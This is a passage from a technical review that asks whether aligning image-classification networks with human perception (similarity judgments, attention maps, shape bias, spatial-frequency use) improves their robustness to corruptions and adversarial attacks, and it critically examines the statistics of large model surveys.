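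The results probably differ from AligNet's because the human judgments involve different information. Comparing the layout of two scenes requires noticing where things are, which helps with depth and counting but can distract from what the things are. The THINGS judgments compare kinds of objects, so they are more useful for classification. A network can become more human-like by either measure and still lose accuracy on a task that needs different information. Similarly, the simplest transformation in the 2023 experiment improved the broad grouping of objects but made finer distinctions worse.

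Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their models ignore context, although people may group the same three pictures differently in different situations. The models also average over people, whose concepts may vary with culture and experience. Human judgment is also flawed, so perfect agreement with it may not be desirable in a technical system.

### Training networks to look where people look

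Networks can also be trained on data about which image regions matter to people. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel et al., 2022) compared these regions with those that matter to 84 networks and found that the more accurate networks relied on less human-like regions. It then introduced a training method, the neural harmonizer, that made networks rely on more human-like regions and also made them more accurate.

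The human data come from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of a picture that are most useful for recognizing the object. Combining many players' marks gives a map of the important regions. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) used such maps of 200,000 ImageNet pictures to train six networks of different designs. These harmonized networks predicted activity in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex better than other networks did.

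The network's own map comes from its gradients with respect to the pixels. The researchers add a penalty for differences from the human map:

L = L_task + λ Σ_i ‖[z(P_i(g))]⁺ − [z(P_i(φ))]⁺‖

Here g is the network's map and φ the human one. P_i blurs a map and reduces its resolution, and the sum covers several levels of blur, so the two maps have to agree in outline as well as in detail. The function z shifts and rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. Pictures without a human map contribute only to the ordinary classification loss, L_task. (The full loss also includes a standard penalty on large weights.)

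Attackers also use gradients, so harmonization could plausibly affect attacks. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Alignment*. For each network, they measured the smallest perturbation that changed its answer and how much it overlapped with the features people use to recognize the object. Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones required larger, more visible perturbations, but these overlapped less with the features people use. Successful attacks on harmonized networks were relatively visible and also fell on features that matter to people. The researchers argue that such attacks are less of a threat, because a person is more likely to notice them or to be affected in the same way.

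The change in location is close to what the training asked for. The change in size is more surprising, because the harmonization penalty does not directly limit how sensitive a network is. To a first approximation, the Euclidean size of the smallest successful perturbation is

‖δ‖ ≈ m / ‖∇m‖

where m is the margin by which the right category leads its closest rival, and ‖∇m‖ is the length of that margin's gradient. With a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 10, an attacker needs a perturbation of about 0.2. If every entry of the gradient doubled, 0.1 would be enough. But doubling every entry of a map leaves its standardized version unchanged, so the penalty would be the same. A network could therefore look in all the right places and still be very easy to fool. Any increase in the size of the required perturbation must come from some indirect effect of training, such as ignoring unreliable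 background features.

Even when a perturbation falls on a dog's face, people may not change their answer, because it can be too faint to see, or visible without making the dog harder to recognize. Meaningful-looking gradients don't guarantee robustness either. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense had them and still failed.

Harmonization also needs its own controls. Photographers usually put the main object near the center, so a fixed blob in the middle of every picture would resemble many of the human maps. Automatically drawn outlines of the objects would resemble them even more. Training models with each of these in place of the human maps would show whether any benefit comes from marking the parts people find informative, such as a dog's face instead of its back, or only from marking where the object is.

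### Milder errors and better-placed doubt

Human likeness can also help a network without reducing the number of errors, either by making the errors milder or by lowering the network's confidence when it is likely to be wrong. AligNet should make errors milder because it moves related categories closer together and unrelated ones further apart. A network that misclassifies an animal should then be more likely to label it as another animal than as a piece of furniture.

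The BREEDS results support this indirectly. These tests use broad categories as answers, so higher accuracy means the classifier more often puts an unfamiliar kind of object in the right general group. But Muttenthaler and colleagues did not measure how serious the remaining errors were. Researchers could count errors as Federer and colleagues did in their V1 experiment, and compare the teachers with and without human data.

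There is better evidence about uncertainty. People take longer to choose the odd one out when the choice is difficult, and the Levels participants were slower on triplets about which they disagreed. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared these response times with how evenly each network spread its probabilities over the three options. A correlation of 1 would mean that the network was most uncertain exactly where people were slowest:

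| Triplets | Before AligNet | After AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | −0.01 to 0.18 | 0.33 to 0.38 |
| All from one category | 0.05 to 0.16 | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 0.21 to 0.43 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

(The *Nature* text gives the highest range for triplets from three different categories, but the detailed results in the preprint support the figures shown here.)

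Here the human data made a clear difference. For every network and every kind of triplet, the correlation was significantly higher with the human-trained teacher than with the ordinary one. Learning from the ordinary teacher even lowered DINOv2's correlations. This makes sense, because the human-trained teacher had learned how people split on each triplet, and the students learned those proportions from it. The students' uncertainty also matched that of new people viewing new pictures, so they had not just memorized the THINGS responses.

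However, the result concerns uncertainty about similarity. A network that is uncertain which of three pictures is the odd one out may still be overconfident when it names an object. Human hesitation also predicts a network's errors imperfectly. People can be quick and certain about a photograph that a network gets wrong, and the network should then be less confident than they are.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) worked with classification directly in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They asked people to categorize the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 and collected about 50 answers for each. Ordinary training treats one category as entirely right and the others as equally wrong. Peterson and colleagues used the full distribution of answers as the target instead:

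L = −Σ_k p_k log q_k

Here p_k is the share of people who chose category k, and q_k is the network's probability for it. If 60 percent of people see a cat in a blurry picture and 40 percent see a dog, the loss is lowest when the network gives the same probabilities. With the usual label, "cat", the loss would keep falling as the network's probability for "cat" approached 100 percent.

Networks trained this way had more human-like uncertainty, generalized better to test sets increasingly unlike the training pictures, and were more resistant to adversarial attacks. The attack results predate AutoAttack, so they are weaker evidence than the generalization results.

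Softer targets can help even when they contain no human information. Label smoothing, a common technique, gives the right category the same share for every picture, such as 90 percent, and splits the rest equally among the other categories. Comparing human distributions with smoothed labels of the same average softness tests whether it matters which wrong answers people consider plausible. A stricter test swaps the human distributions among pictures of the same category, so that a clear photograph of a cat might get the answers people gave for a blurry one. If the swapped targets worked equally well, the network would have learned from the human answers only which categories look alike, for example that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. A small table of similarities between the ten categories could supply that.

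## Teaching networks to rely on shape

Vision models often make mistakes in the odd-one-out task because they rely on color and texture, while people recognize objects mainly by shape. Researchers can teach a network to use shape without collecting human data, by altering the training pictures so that texture no longer indicates what the object is. The first networks trained this way also handled noise and several other distortions better, and a preference for shape became the best-known human trait said to make networks robust. Later experiments increased this preference by other means, but robustness did not reliably improve.

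### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and networks on pictures whose shape and texture point to different categories. One picture shows a cat with elephant skin. People see a cat, but an ordinary ResNet50 gives "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 percent, and its next two guesses are a lemur and a black swan.

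The researchers made 1,280 such pictures with style transfer, a technique that redraws one image using the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from photographs of single objects in 16 categories, and the textures came from close-ups of fur or skin, or from pictures crowded with one kind of object, such as bottles. All four networks tested had recognized the original photographs correctly. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories.

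Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network labels 30 pictures by shape, 50 by texture and 20 as something else, its shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5 percent, because the measure excludes the 20 other answers. A network can therefore raise its score by giving fewer texture answers, without getting better at recognizing shapes.

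People had a shape bias of 96 percent. The four networks ranged from 17 to 43 percent, with ResNet50 at 22 percent. Another ten people were asked to ignore shape and answer by texture, but they still often chose the shape.

### Training on restyled pictures

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks prefer texture because texture is enough to sort ImageNet pictures into categories. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ImageNet pictures. The researchers therefore redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. When they trained and tested both networks on the redrawn pictures, the small-patch network scored 10 percent and a ResNet50 scored 79 percent.

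Training on the restyled pictures raised ResNet50's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent. The network also did better on almost all of a first set of distortions, including noise and low contrast, although it had seen none of them in training. Blur was the exception. Geirhos and colleagues credited the reliance on shape, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave an object's shape fairly intact.

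The results on ImageNet-C, the standard corruption test, fit this explanation less well. Corruption error here is relative to that of AlexNet, an older network that counts as 100, so lower is better:

| Training pictures | Corruption error | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 76.1% |
| Restyled | 77.3 | 60.2% |
| Both | 69.3 | 74.6% |
| Both, then ordinary again | 73.8 | 76.7% |

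The network trained only on restyled pictures, which had the 81 percent shape bias, had about the same overall error as the ordinary network. It did better on noise but much worse on brightness changes, JPEG compression and two of the four kinds of blur. Overall error fell clearly only when the training also included ordinary pictures.

### Raising shape bias without restyling

Restyling makes texture useless as a clue, but it also makes the training pictures far more varied. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects by also training networks on edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings that keep an object's contours and discard its texture. If relying on shape makes a network more robust, training on edge maps should help about as much as training on restyled photographs.

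The researchers used ResNet18 and 20 ImageNet categories. Most networks learned first from one kind of altered picture and then from a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. All of them reached about 87 percent on clean pictures, so differences in general skill can't explain the results. The table shows their answers to 100 cue-conflict pictures and their average accuracy on 15 corruptions:

| Altered pictures used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
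|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then restyled photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers, but accuracy on corrupted pictures fell slightly. Training on the blended pictures gave the best accuracy on corrupted pictures but the fewest shape answers of any altered set. All four networks trained on restyled pictures scored above 71 percent, while the other two scored below 65 percent. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles made the networks robust and that shape bias was mostly a byproduct.

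The researchers counted shape answers instead of using the standard formula, which affects the ranking. By the formula, the network trained on restyled photographs has the highest shape bias, at 34/36 or 94 percent, because it almost never answered by texture. The edge-map network has 75 percent. The conclusion still holds, because the ordinary network, with only 22 percent, handled corruptions slightly better than the edge-map network, and the blended network, with 63 percent, handled them best. The researchers also cut pictures into 16 tiles and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape. This hurt the edge-map network more than the one trained on restyled photographs, so the edge maps had taught it to depend on shape.

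The pattern held for three other architectures and in a partial test with 200 categories. With ResNet50, edge maps raised the number of shape answers from 65 to 164 out of 400 but lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures from 58 to 52 percent. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

Ordinary networks may already contain much of what they need. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on normal photographs and retrained only the settings that scale and shift its features, leaving the filters that compute those features unchanged. Retraining on blurred pictures raised its accuracy on blur from 43 to 77 percent. Retraining on restyled pictures doubled its shape answers, from 63 to 130 out of 400. The filters had already picked up the relevant information, but the network had given it little weight. (This is not a practical defense, because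 the network practiced on the same kind of corruption that it later faced in the test.)

### Forty-eight ways to train one network

Mummadi and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, included them in a comparison of 48 ResNet50 networks that differed only in how researchers had trained them. Keeping the architecture fixed matters because architecture can affect both shape bias and robustness. The attack was projected gradient descent with a very small limit of 0.5/255. Some of the networks show how loosely shape bias and robustness are connected:

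| Training | Shape bias | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 18.4% |
| Restyled pictures only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 12.3% |
| Noisy pictures | 51% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 48.3% |
| Two kinds of strong random alteration | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 40.4% |
| Newer general-purpose recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 39.9% |
| Adversarial training at 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% | 38.8% | 66.4% |
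| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 52.6% |

The network trained on restyled pictures was far more shape-biased than the ordinary one but easier to attack. However, it kept a larger share of its clean accuracy on corrupted pictures, about 66 percent compared with 54 percent for the ordinary network. The newer recipe improved accuracy on both corrupted and attacked pictures but slightly lowered shape bias.

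Across all 48 networks, those with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary test pictures. Among networks without adversarial training, those with more shape bias were better only at recognizing sketches, artworks and restyled pictures. This is unsurprising, because those images lack the usual textures.

Shape bias rose steadily as the attacks used in adversarial training grew stronger. Robustness training can therefore produce shape bias, so robustness and shape bias would correlate even if shape bias offered no protection. Hoak and colleagues' finding that texture and shape benchmarks are among the best predictors of adversarial robustness thus doesn't by itself show that shape bias protects networks, and neither does the greater reliance on shape in networks guided by later visual areas.

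Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack peaked at a shape bias of about 50 percent. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best, but the peak could also be due to their weak attack. The network trained on perturbations of up to 8/255 lost only 2 percentage points under attack, and it scored below the network trained at 1/255 only because it was much less accurate on clean pictures. Under a stronger attack, the peak would probably move toward the more shape-biased networks.

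Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how well each network recognized pictures from only their coarse or only their fine detail. Reliance on coarse detail correlated with resistance to attacks, but not with the other kinds of generalization. Networks that could recognize some pictures from fine detail alone tended to do better on everything except attacks, although even the best recognized only about a tenth of the pictures this way. The researchers conclude that no single preference predicts how well a network generalizes. These correlations can't rule out that several preferences together might.

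### The narrow band people use

Human vision doesn't simply favor coarse detail either. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which spatial frequencies 14 people and 76 networks use to recognize objects. They added noise to gray, low-contrast photographs, one frequency range at a time, and found how much it took to reduce accuracy to 50 percent. If strong noise in a range barely reduces accuracy, the person or network isn't relying on that range.

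Noise disturbed people mainly between 28 and 56 cycles per image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, these are waves 4 to 8 pixels long. The width of such a band, in octaves, is the number of times the frequency doubles from one end to the other:

width = log₂(highest frequency / lowest frequency) = log₂(56/28) = 1

The networks' frequency bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide. A 4-octave band covers a sixteenfold range of frequencies, so noise that is too coarse or too fine to bother a person can still mislead a network.

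This complicates Li and colleagues' explanation of the mouse V1 results, which was that relying on low frequencies makes a network robust. If people were robust for the same reason, low-frequency noise should disturb them badly, but it has little effect. People seem to ignore coarse noise as well as fine noise. However, the size of the human band may depend on the method, since Subramanian and colleagues note that removing frequencies from a picture gives different results from covering them with noise.

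Blurring a picture also leaves part of the human band intact, so the robustness that Li and colleagues gained from blur could have come from that medium detail. To test this, Shao and colleagues trained some networks on pictures with only the human band scrambled, and others on pictures with only the coarsest detail (below 3.5 cycles per image) scrambled. Both made networks easier to attack, but scrambling the coarsest detail had the larger effect. They also found that steering networks toward the human band reduces robustness. Together, these results are good evidence that the gain from blur did not come from medium detail. Networks seem to need coarse detail to resist attacks, even though people can recognize objects without much of it.

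Adversarial training makes networks less like people in the width of the spatial-frequency band they use to recognize objects. Subramanian and colleagues compared ResNet50 networks that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training. The more robust networks had wider bands, and one of them had the widest band of all 76 networks in the study. Yet adversarial training also raises shape bias, which makes networks more like people.

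Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust. Shao and colleagues' experiments are evidence against this for attacks, at least when the narrowing is done by scrambling everything outside the human band. Narrowing might still help with corruptions. Among Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, those with narrower bands tended to be more accurate on corrupted pictures, but the adversarially trained networks account for part of that trend.

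### Networks with human-level shape bias

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that vision transformers rely more on shape by default than ResNets, an older design, and that training them on images and text together, as in CLIP, increases this reliance. These models still rely on shape less than people do. The only models known to match people at the time were image generators that researchers had turned into classifiers. Such a classifier tries each possible label and picks the one with which the generator best accounts for the picture.

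*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 99 percent for the image generator Imagen, 93 percent for Stable Diffusion and 92 percent for Parti. Individual people range from 92 to 99 percent. These classifiers also came close to human accuracy on distorted pictures, so shape bias and one kind of robustness rose together. But they differ from ordinary classifiers in their training data, size and objective, and any of these could be responsible. Imagen and Stable Diffusion, for instance, learn by removing noise from images, and the ResNet50 trained on noisy pictures in the table above shows that noise alone can raise both shape bias and resistance to weak attacks. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also found that generative models have a stronger shape bias than traditional networks.

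A high score does not prove that a model recognizes shapes well. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a test with cue-conflict pictures in which the misleading texture covered the object but not the background. This change raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled pictures had, although the networks themselves were the same.

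In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened shape, texture or color one at a time, instead of putting them in conflict, and measured how much recognition suffered. Ordinary networks depended mostly on local shape (the form of small parts) and less on texture than the cue-conflict test suggests. Networks for medical images relied more on color, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture, so the human preference for shape may not suit every task.

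The most direct test of shape recognition is to remove everything except the outline. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports on a study in which Kato, He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 altered pictures of everyday things. Some were plain black silhouettes. Others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner detail but removed its outline. All the networks did worse than people on the silhouettes, and none reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. A network can favor shape when shape and texture conflict and still be poor at recognizing shape alone. The cue-conflict score is therefore a weak guide to whether a network has acquired the human ability that was supposed to make it robust.

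## Surveys of hundreds of existing models

Researchers can score existing networks for human likeness and for robustness, then check whether the two rise together. Two large surveys did this and got different results. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 networks and found that the most human-like were by far the most accurate on difficult photographs, sketches and artworks. Hoak and colleagues compared 144 networks and found that average brain and behavior scores barely predict resistance to deliberate attacks. The surveys measured different kinds of likeness and different kinds of robustness, so both results can be right. But both count closely related networks as independent evidence, which makes their correlations look more certain than they are.

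### Learning from a teacher who sees things differently

Sucholutsky and Griffiths start from a theory of why likeness should help a network learn. In it, a teacher describes a new object that the learner can't see, but only by answering triplet questions, such as whether the object is more like a cat or a truck. Each answer gives the learner at most one bit of information. If teacher and learner represent everything identically, the number of answers the learner needs grows at least in proportion to d log n, where n is the number of familiar objects and d is the number of dimensions in which objects can differ.

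Now suppose that the two disagree on a share e of all triplets. From the learner's side, each answer is wrong with probability e, as if it had come over a line that randomly flips bits. Information theorists call such a line a binary symmetric channel. The amount of reliable information that each bit carries is the channel's capacity:

C(e) = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

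H(e) measures the uncertainty about whether an answer is flipped. The learner needs at least 1/C(e) answers for each reliable bit, so the total becomes proportional to d log n / C(e). With e = 0.1, H is 0.469 and C is 0.531, so the learner needs about 1.9 times (1/0.531) as many answers as with perfect agreement.

| Share of triplets on which they disagree | Capacity | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
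|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 1.9 |

The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half because a learner who knows that 90 percent of the answers are wrong can reverse them all and be right 90 percent of the time. If people are the teacher and a network is the learner, the theory predicts a U-shaped relationship between how often the two agree and how well the network learns. Networks that agree with people very often or very rarely should learn from few examples, and those that agree about half the time should learn badly.

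The theory treats disagreements as random, but real disagreements are systematic. A network that groups pictures by color will always put red cars with red apples, unlike people, but may group animals exactly as people do.

This matters most for adversarial examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths extend the theory to them in a supplement, where they define an adversarial example as the object on which teacher and learner disagree about the most triplets. They prove that more agreement overall means less expected disagreement on this worst object, but the proof again assumes that disagreements are random and independent of one another. Suppose a network disagrees with people on 10 percent of triplets and each object appears in 1,000 triplets. Under this assumption, an average object has 100 disagreements and the worst of a million objects has only about 150, so adversarial examples as extreme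 as the ones that fool real networks would almost never occur. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that a human-like network will resist an attacker who searches for its weak points.

### Results for 491 networks

The networks came from PyTorch Image Models, a public library. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared each network with similarity judgments that about 1,200 people had made on six sets of images. They used three scores. The Pearson score compares the sizes of the similarities, the Spearman score compares only their order, and the third measures agreement on triplets. The Spearman and triplet scores rank the networks almost identically.

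For each score, they picked out the five most human-like networks, the five closest to the average and the five least human-like. The table shows the accuracy of the groups chosen by Pearson score:

| Networks | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most human-like | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Five closest to average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Five least human-like | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

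With the triplet score, the gaps on ImageNet-A are smaller (44.6, 18.4 and 30.0 percent) but the order is the same.

These group averages don't take into account that some networks are simply better classifiers. Across the 491 networks, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures correlates at 0.81 with accuracy on ImageNet-A. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore also computed partial correlations, which remove whatever a straight-line relationship with ImageNet accuracy can explain. For likeness x, robustness y and ImageNet accuracy z, the formula is

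r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

If likeness correlated at 0.5 with ImageNet accuracy, for example, it would correlate at 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.41, with ImageNet-A accuracy even if the two had no other connection. A raw correlation of 0.5 between likeness and ImageNet-A accuracy would then shrink to a partial correlation of about 0.19 after controlling for ImageNet accuracy.

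The partial correlations with ImageNet-A were 0.15 to 0.24, depending on the score. Squared, they account for 2 to 6 percent of the remaining variation. The link is statistically significant if the networks are independent, but it is much weaker than the averages of five suggest. Likeness was more strongly linked to learning from few examples, accounting for about 20 percent of the variation when networks learned CIFAR-100 categories from one picture each. It predicted less for pictures of clothing, and even less for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs that people had judged.

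### A mismatch between the theory and the test

The partial correlations don't use the likeness score itself. Because they expected a U-shape, Sucholutsky and Griffiths used each network's squared distance from the average network:

z² = ((x − μ) / σ)²

x is the network's likeness score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all 491 networks. If the mean were 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.1, networks scoring 0.7 and 0.3 would both get a z² of 4. A positive correlation with z² therefore means that networks with unusual scores do better, whether those scores are high or low. The five networks with the highest likeness scores beat the five with the lowest on every test, which is better evidence for likeness itself. The researchers also report that the plain score correlated somewhat more strongly with ImageNet-A than z² did.

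More seriously, the theory puts the low point of the U where network and people agree only by chance, while z² puts it at the average network. The two points differ unless the average network agrees with people no better than chance. For the Pearson score, which gave the strongest results, chance agreement means a correlation of 0. Almost any network that can sort photographs will put two dogs closer together than a dog and a truck, so it should score above 0. The theory predicts that more agreement always helps once a network is above chance. If the least human-like networks are still above chance, their good results count against the theory instead of confirming it.

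A simpler explanation for the left side of the U is that a few good networks happen to have low scores. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that all the BEiT networks are very unlike humans but learn well from few examples. Their list includes four BEiT networks, which could fill four of the bottom five places. U-shapes can also arise without a noisy teacher. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples and found that the similarity within a pair fell and then rose as the samples grew. In their experiments, networks that generalized better were not necessarily more alike.

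Training data may explain the right side of the U. Several of the 491 networks learned from far more pictures than the standard ImageNet set contains, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that training first on the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 14 million pictures in 21,000 categories, tended to make networks more human-like. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the ImageNet-A test, reports that training first on this larger set raised a ResNet50's accuracy on the test from 2.2 to 11.4 percent.

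Correcting for ImageNet accuracy removes this effect only if extra data helps equally on both tests. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, showed that it sometimes doesn't. They tested 204 networks and defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

where β is the accuracy on the shifted test that ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy achieve. A network can be more accurate than others on difficult pictures and still have an effective robustness of zero, because it is equally far ahead on easy ones. Among all the training methods they examined, only larger and more diverse datasets gave effective robustness on several natural shifts, and even these did not always help.

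ImageNet-A causes another problem because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only pictures that ResNet50 networks got wrong. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures and ended with 80. Taori and colleagues found that, as a result, networks weaker than ResNet50 score close to zero on ImageNet-A, while accuracy climbs steeply among stronger ones. A straight line fits this curve badly, and the strongest networks lie above the line. Since Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found a weak U-shaped relationship between likeness and ordinary ImageNet accuracy, their correction may have left some of the effect of accuracy in the correlation with z².

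### Brain-Score against AutoAttack

Hoak and colleagues tested attacks directly. Of the 240 networks they could get from Brain-Score, they removed 89 that did not fit ImageNet or had masked gradients, as well as the seven VOne models. They scored the remaining 144 on 105 benchmarks and ran AutoAttack at three sizes. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average score explains:

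| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioral | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The neural score's 9.4 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. At 1/255, still only a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet, none of the three relationships is statistically significant.

Ordinary accuracy could explain why the relationships weaken. Suppose that a weak attack cuts one network's accuracy from 80 percent on clean pictures to 40 percent, and another's from 40 percent to 30. The first network still has the higher robust accuracy, although the attack hurt it more. Under a stronger attack, the first might fall to 5 percent and the second to 20. Robust accuracy under weak attacks therefore partly measures how well a network recognizes clean pictures, and Hoak and colleagues correlated it with the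 scores without correcting for this.

Higher accuracy on clean pictures can also raise brain scores. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) reported a correlation of 0.90 between Brain-Score and ImageNet accuracy among networks below 70 percent accuracy, but not among more accurate ones. An earlier version of the attack survey lists several networks that appear to have been trained on deliberately small samples of ImageNet, down to one picture per category. These networks would probably score badly on every measure, which would help create a correlation.

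Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. Under the weaker attacks, robust networks tended to score well on benchmarks for V4 and IT. Under the strongest attack, the best neural predictor was how well a network matched V2 responses to natural textures. Shape bias was the best predictor among the engineering benchmarks. Robust networks also tended to resemble people on tests that distort an object's overall shape, which impairs recognition more in people than in most networks.

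Other kinds of likeness were correlated with lower robustness. Among the neural benchmarks, those based on fMRI usually had the most negative correlations, although Shao and colleagues' experiments with fMRI-guided networks might lead us to expect the opposite. The correlations for many behavioral benchmarks also became negative under the two stronger attacks. Adversarial training may be the reason. It makes networks more resistant to attacks but often worse at recognizing clean and corrupted pictures, and many of the behavioral benchmarks compare errors on distorted pictures.

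The earlier version of the survey, which covered 118 networks, found stronger relationships, with the three averages explaining up to 13, 7.1 and 27 percent of the variation. It also concluded from some of the same benchmarks that robust networks prefer texture to shape, whereas the later workshop version says that they rely on shape. The workshop version is correct about the cue-conflict benchmarks. But the relationships shrank by about a quarter when the researchers added more networks, so they depend heavily on which networks are available.

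### Why the surveys differ

The largest difference between the two surveys is that one tested networks on naturally difficult or unusual pictures and the other on deliberate attacks. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes is at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial training even lowered a ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2 to 1.7 percent.

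The two kinds of robustness sometimes overlap. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks handled small changes between neighboring video frames better than expected from their accuracy on single frames, by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one test. But their single-frame accuracy was so much lower than that of ordinary networks that they usually still made more errors.

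Brain likeness can likewise accompany one kind of robustness but not another. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) describes an adversarially trained network with the best Brain-Score for V4 at the time. Its creators expected it to be robust to common corruptions and were surprised that it was not.

The surveys also measured different kinds of likeness. Similarity judgments reflect what people think a picture shows, and a network that groups pictures by meaning should recognize a sketch of a dog more easily. Brain-Score's neural average includes many properties of single V1 neurons that have little to do with meaning, such as how sharply they respond to one orientation. Averaging such different benchmarks may hide a few that matter for robustness.

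Neural scores may also vary too little to be useful. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, networks predicted brain responses almost equally well but differed clearly in how sensitive their predictions were to small changes in the picture. Measurement noise weakens correlations further:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If a likeness score had a reliability of 0.5 and robust accuracy had a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.6 between them would appear as 0.40. The small percentages in the attack survey therefore don't prove that brain likeness is unimportant, but they do show that a high average Brain-Score is not a good reason to expect a network to resist attacks.

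Finally, unlike Hoak and colleagues, Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for ImageNet accuracy. This makes the difference between the surveys harder to explain, because Hoak and colleagues found the weaker link even though accuracy alone should have produced some correlation in their survey, at least under weak attacks.

### Families of networks

Statistical tests usually assume that each network is an independent observation, but some networks in these surveys are closely related. The 491 networks include about 40 versions of a single design, XCiT, which differ in size, resolution and a few training details. The 118 networks in the first attack survey include at least nine numbered versions of ReAlnet. These versions are near-copies, so testing nine of them is closer to making one independent observation than to making nine.

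If all families had m members, the number of independent networks that a survey is worth would be roughly

n_effective = n / [1 + (m − 1) s_x s_y]

Here s_x and s_y are the shares of the variation in likeness and in robustness that lie between families rather than within them. If 144 networks come in families of six and both shares are 0.7, the survey is equivalent to one of about 42 independent networks. A correlation then has to reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.16 for 144 independent networks. The correlation of 0.15 among the 491 networks is significant only if they are equivalent to at least 170 independent ones. The correlation of 0.24 requires only about 67, so it is more likely to be significant.

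One remedy is to compare each network only with others in its family. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a survey of 14 models of electrical brain activity from five families, subtracts each family's average from both measures before correlating them. Any remaining correlation can't come from one family being better at everything. The vision surveys could do the same, and their large families would then be an advantage.

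### The best of 105 benchmarks

Hoak and colleagues looked for the best predictors of robustness among 105 benchmarks, so some will look good by luck. If none were related to robustness, about five would pass the usual 5 percent significance test at each attack size. The largest correlation among 105 unrelated benchmarks would typically be about 0.23 with 144 independent networks, and about 0.41 with the equivalent of 42. The researchers plot their benchmark correlations on a scale from −0.4 to 0.4, so chance could produce values close to the largest they show.

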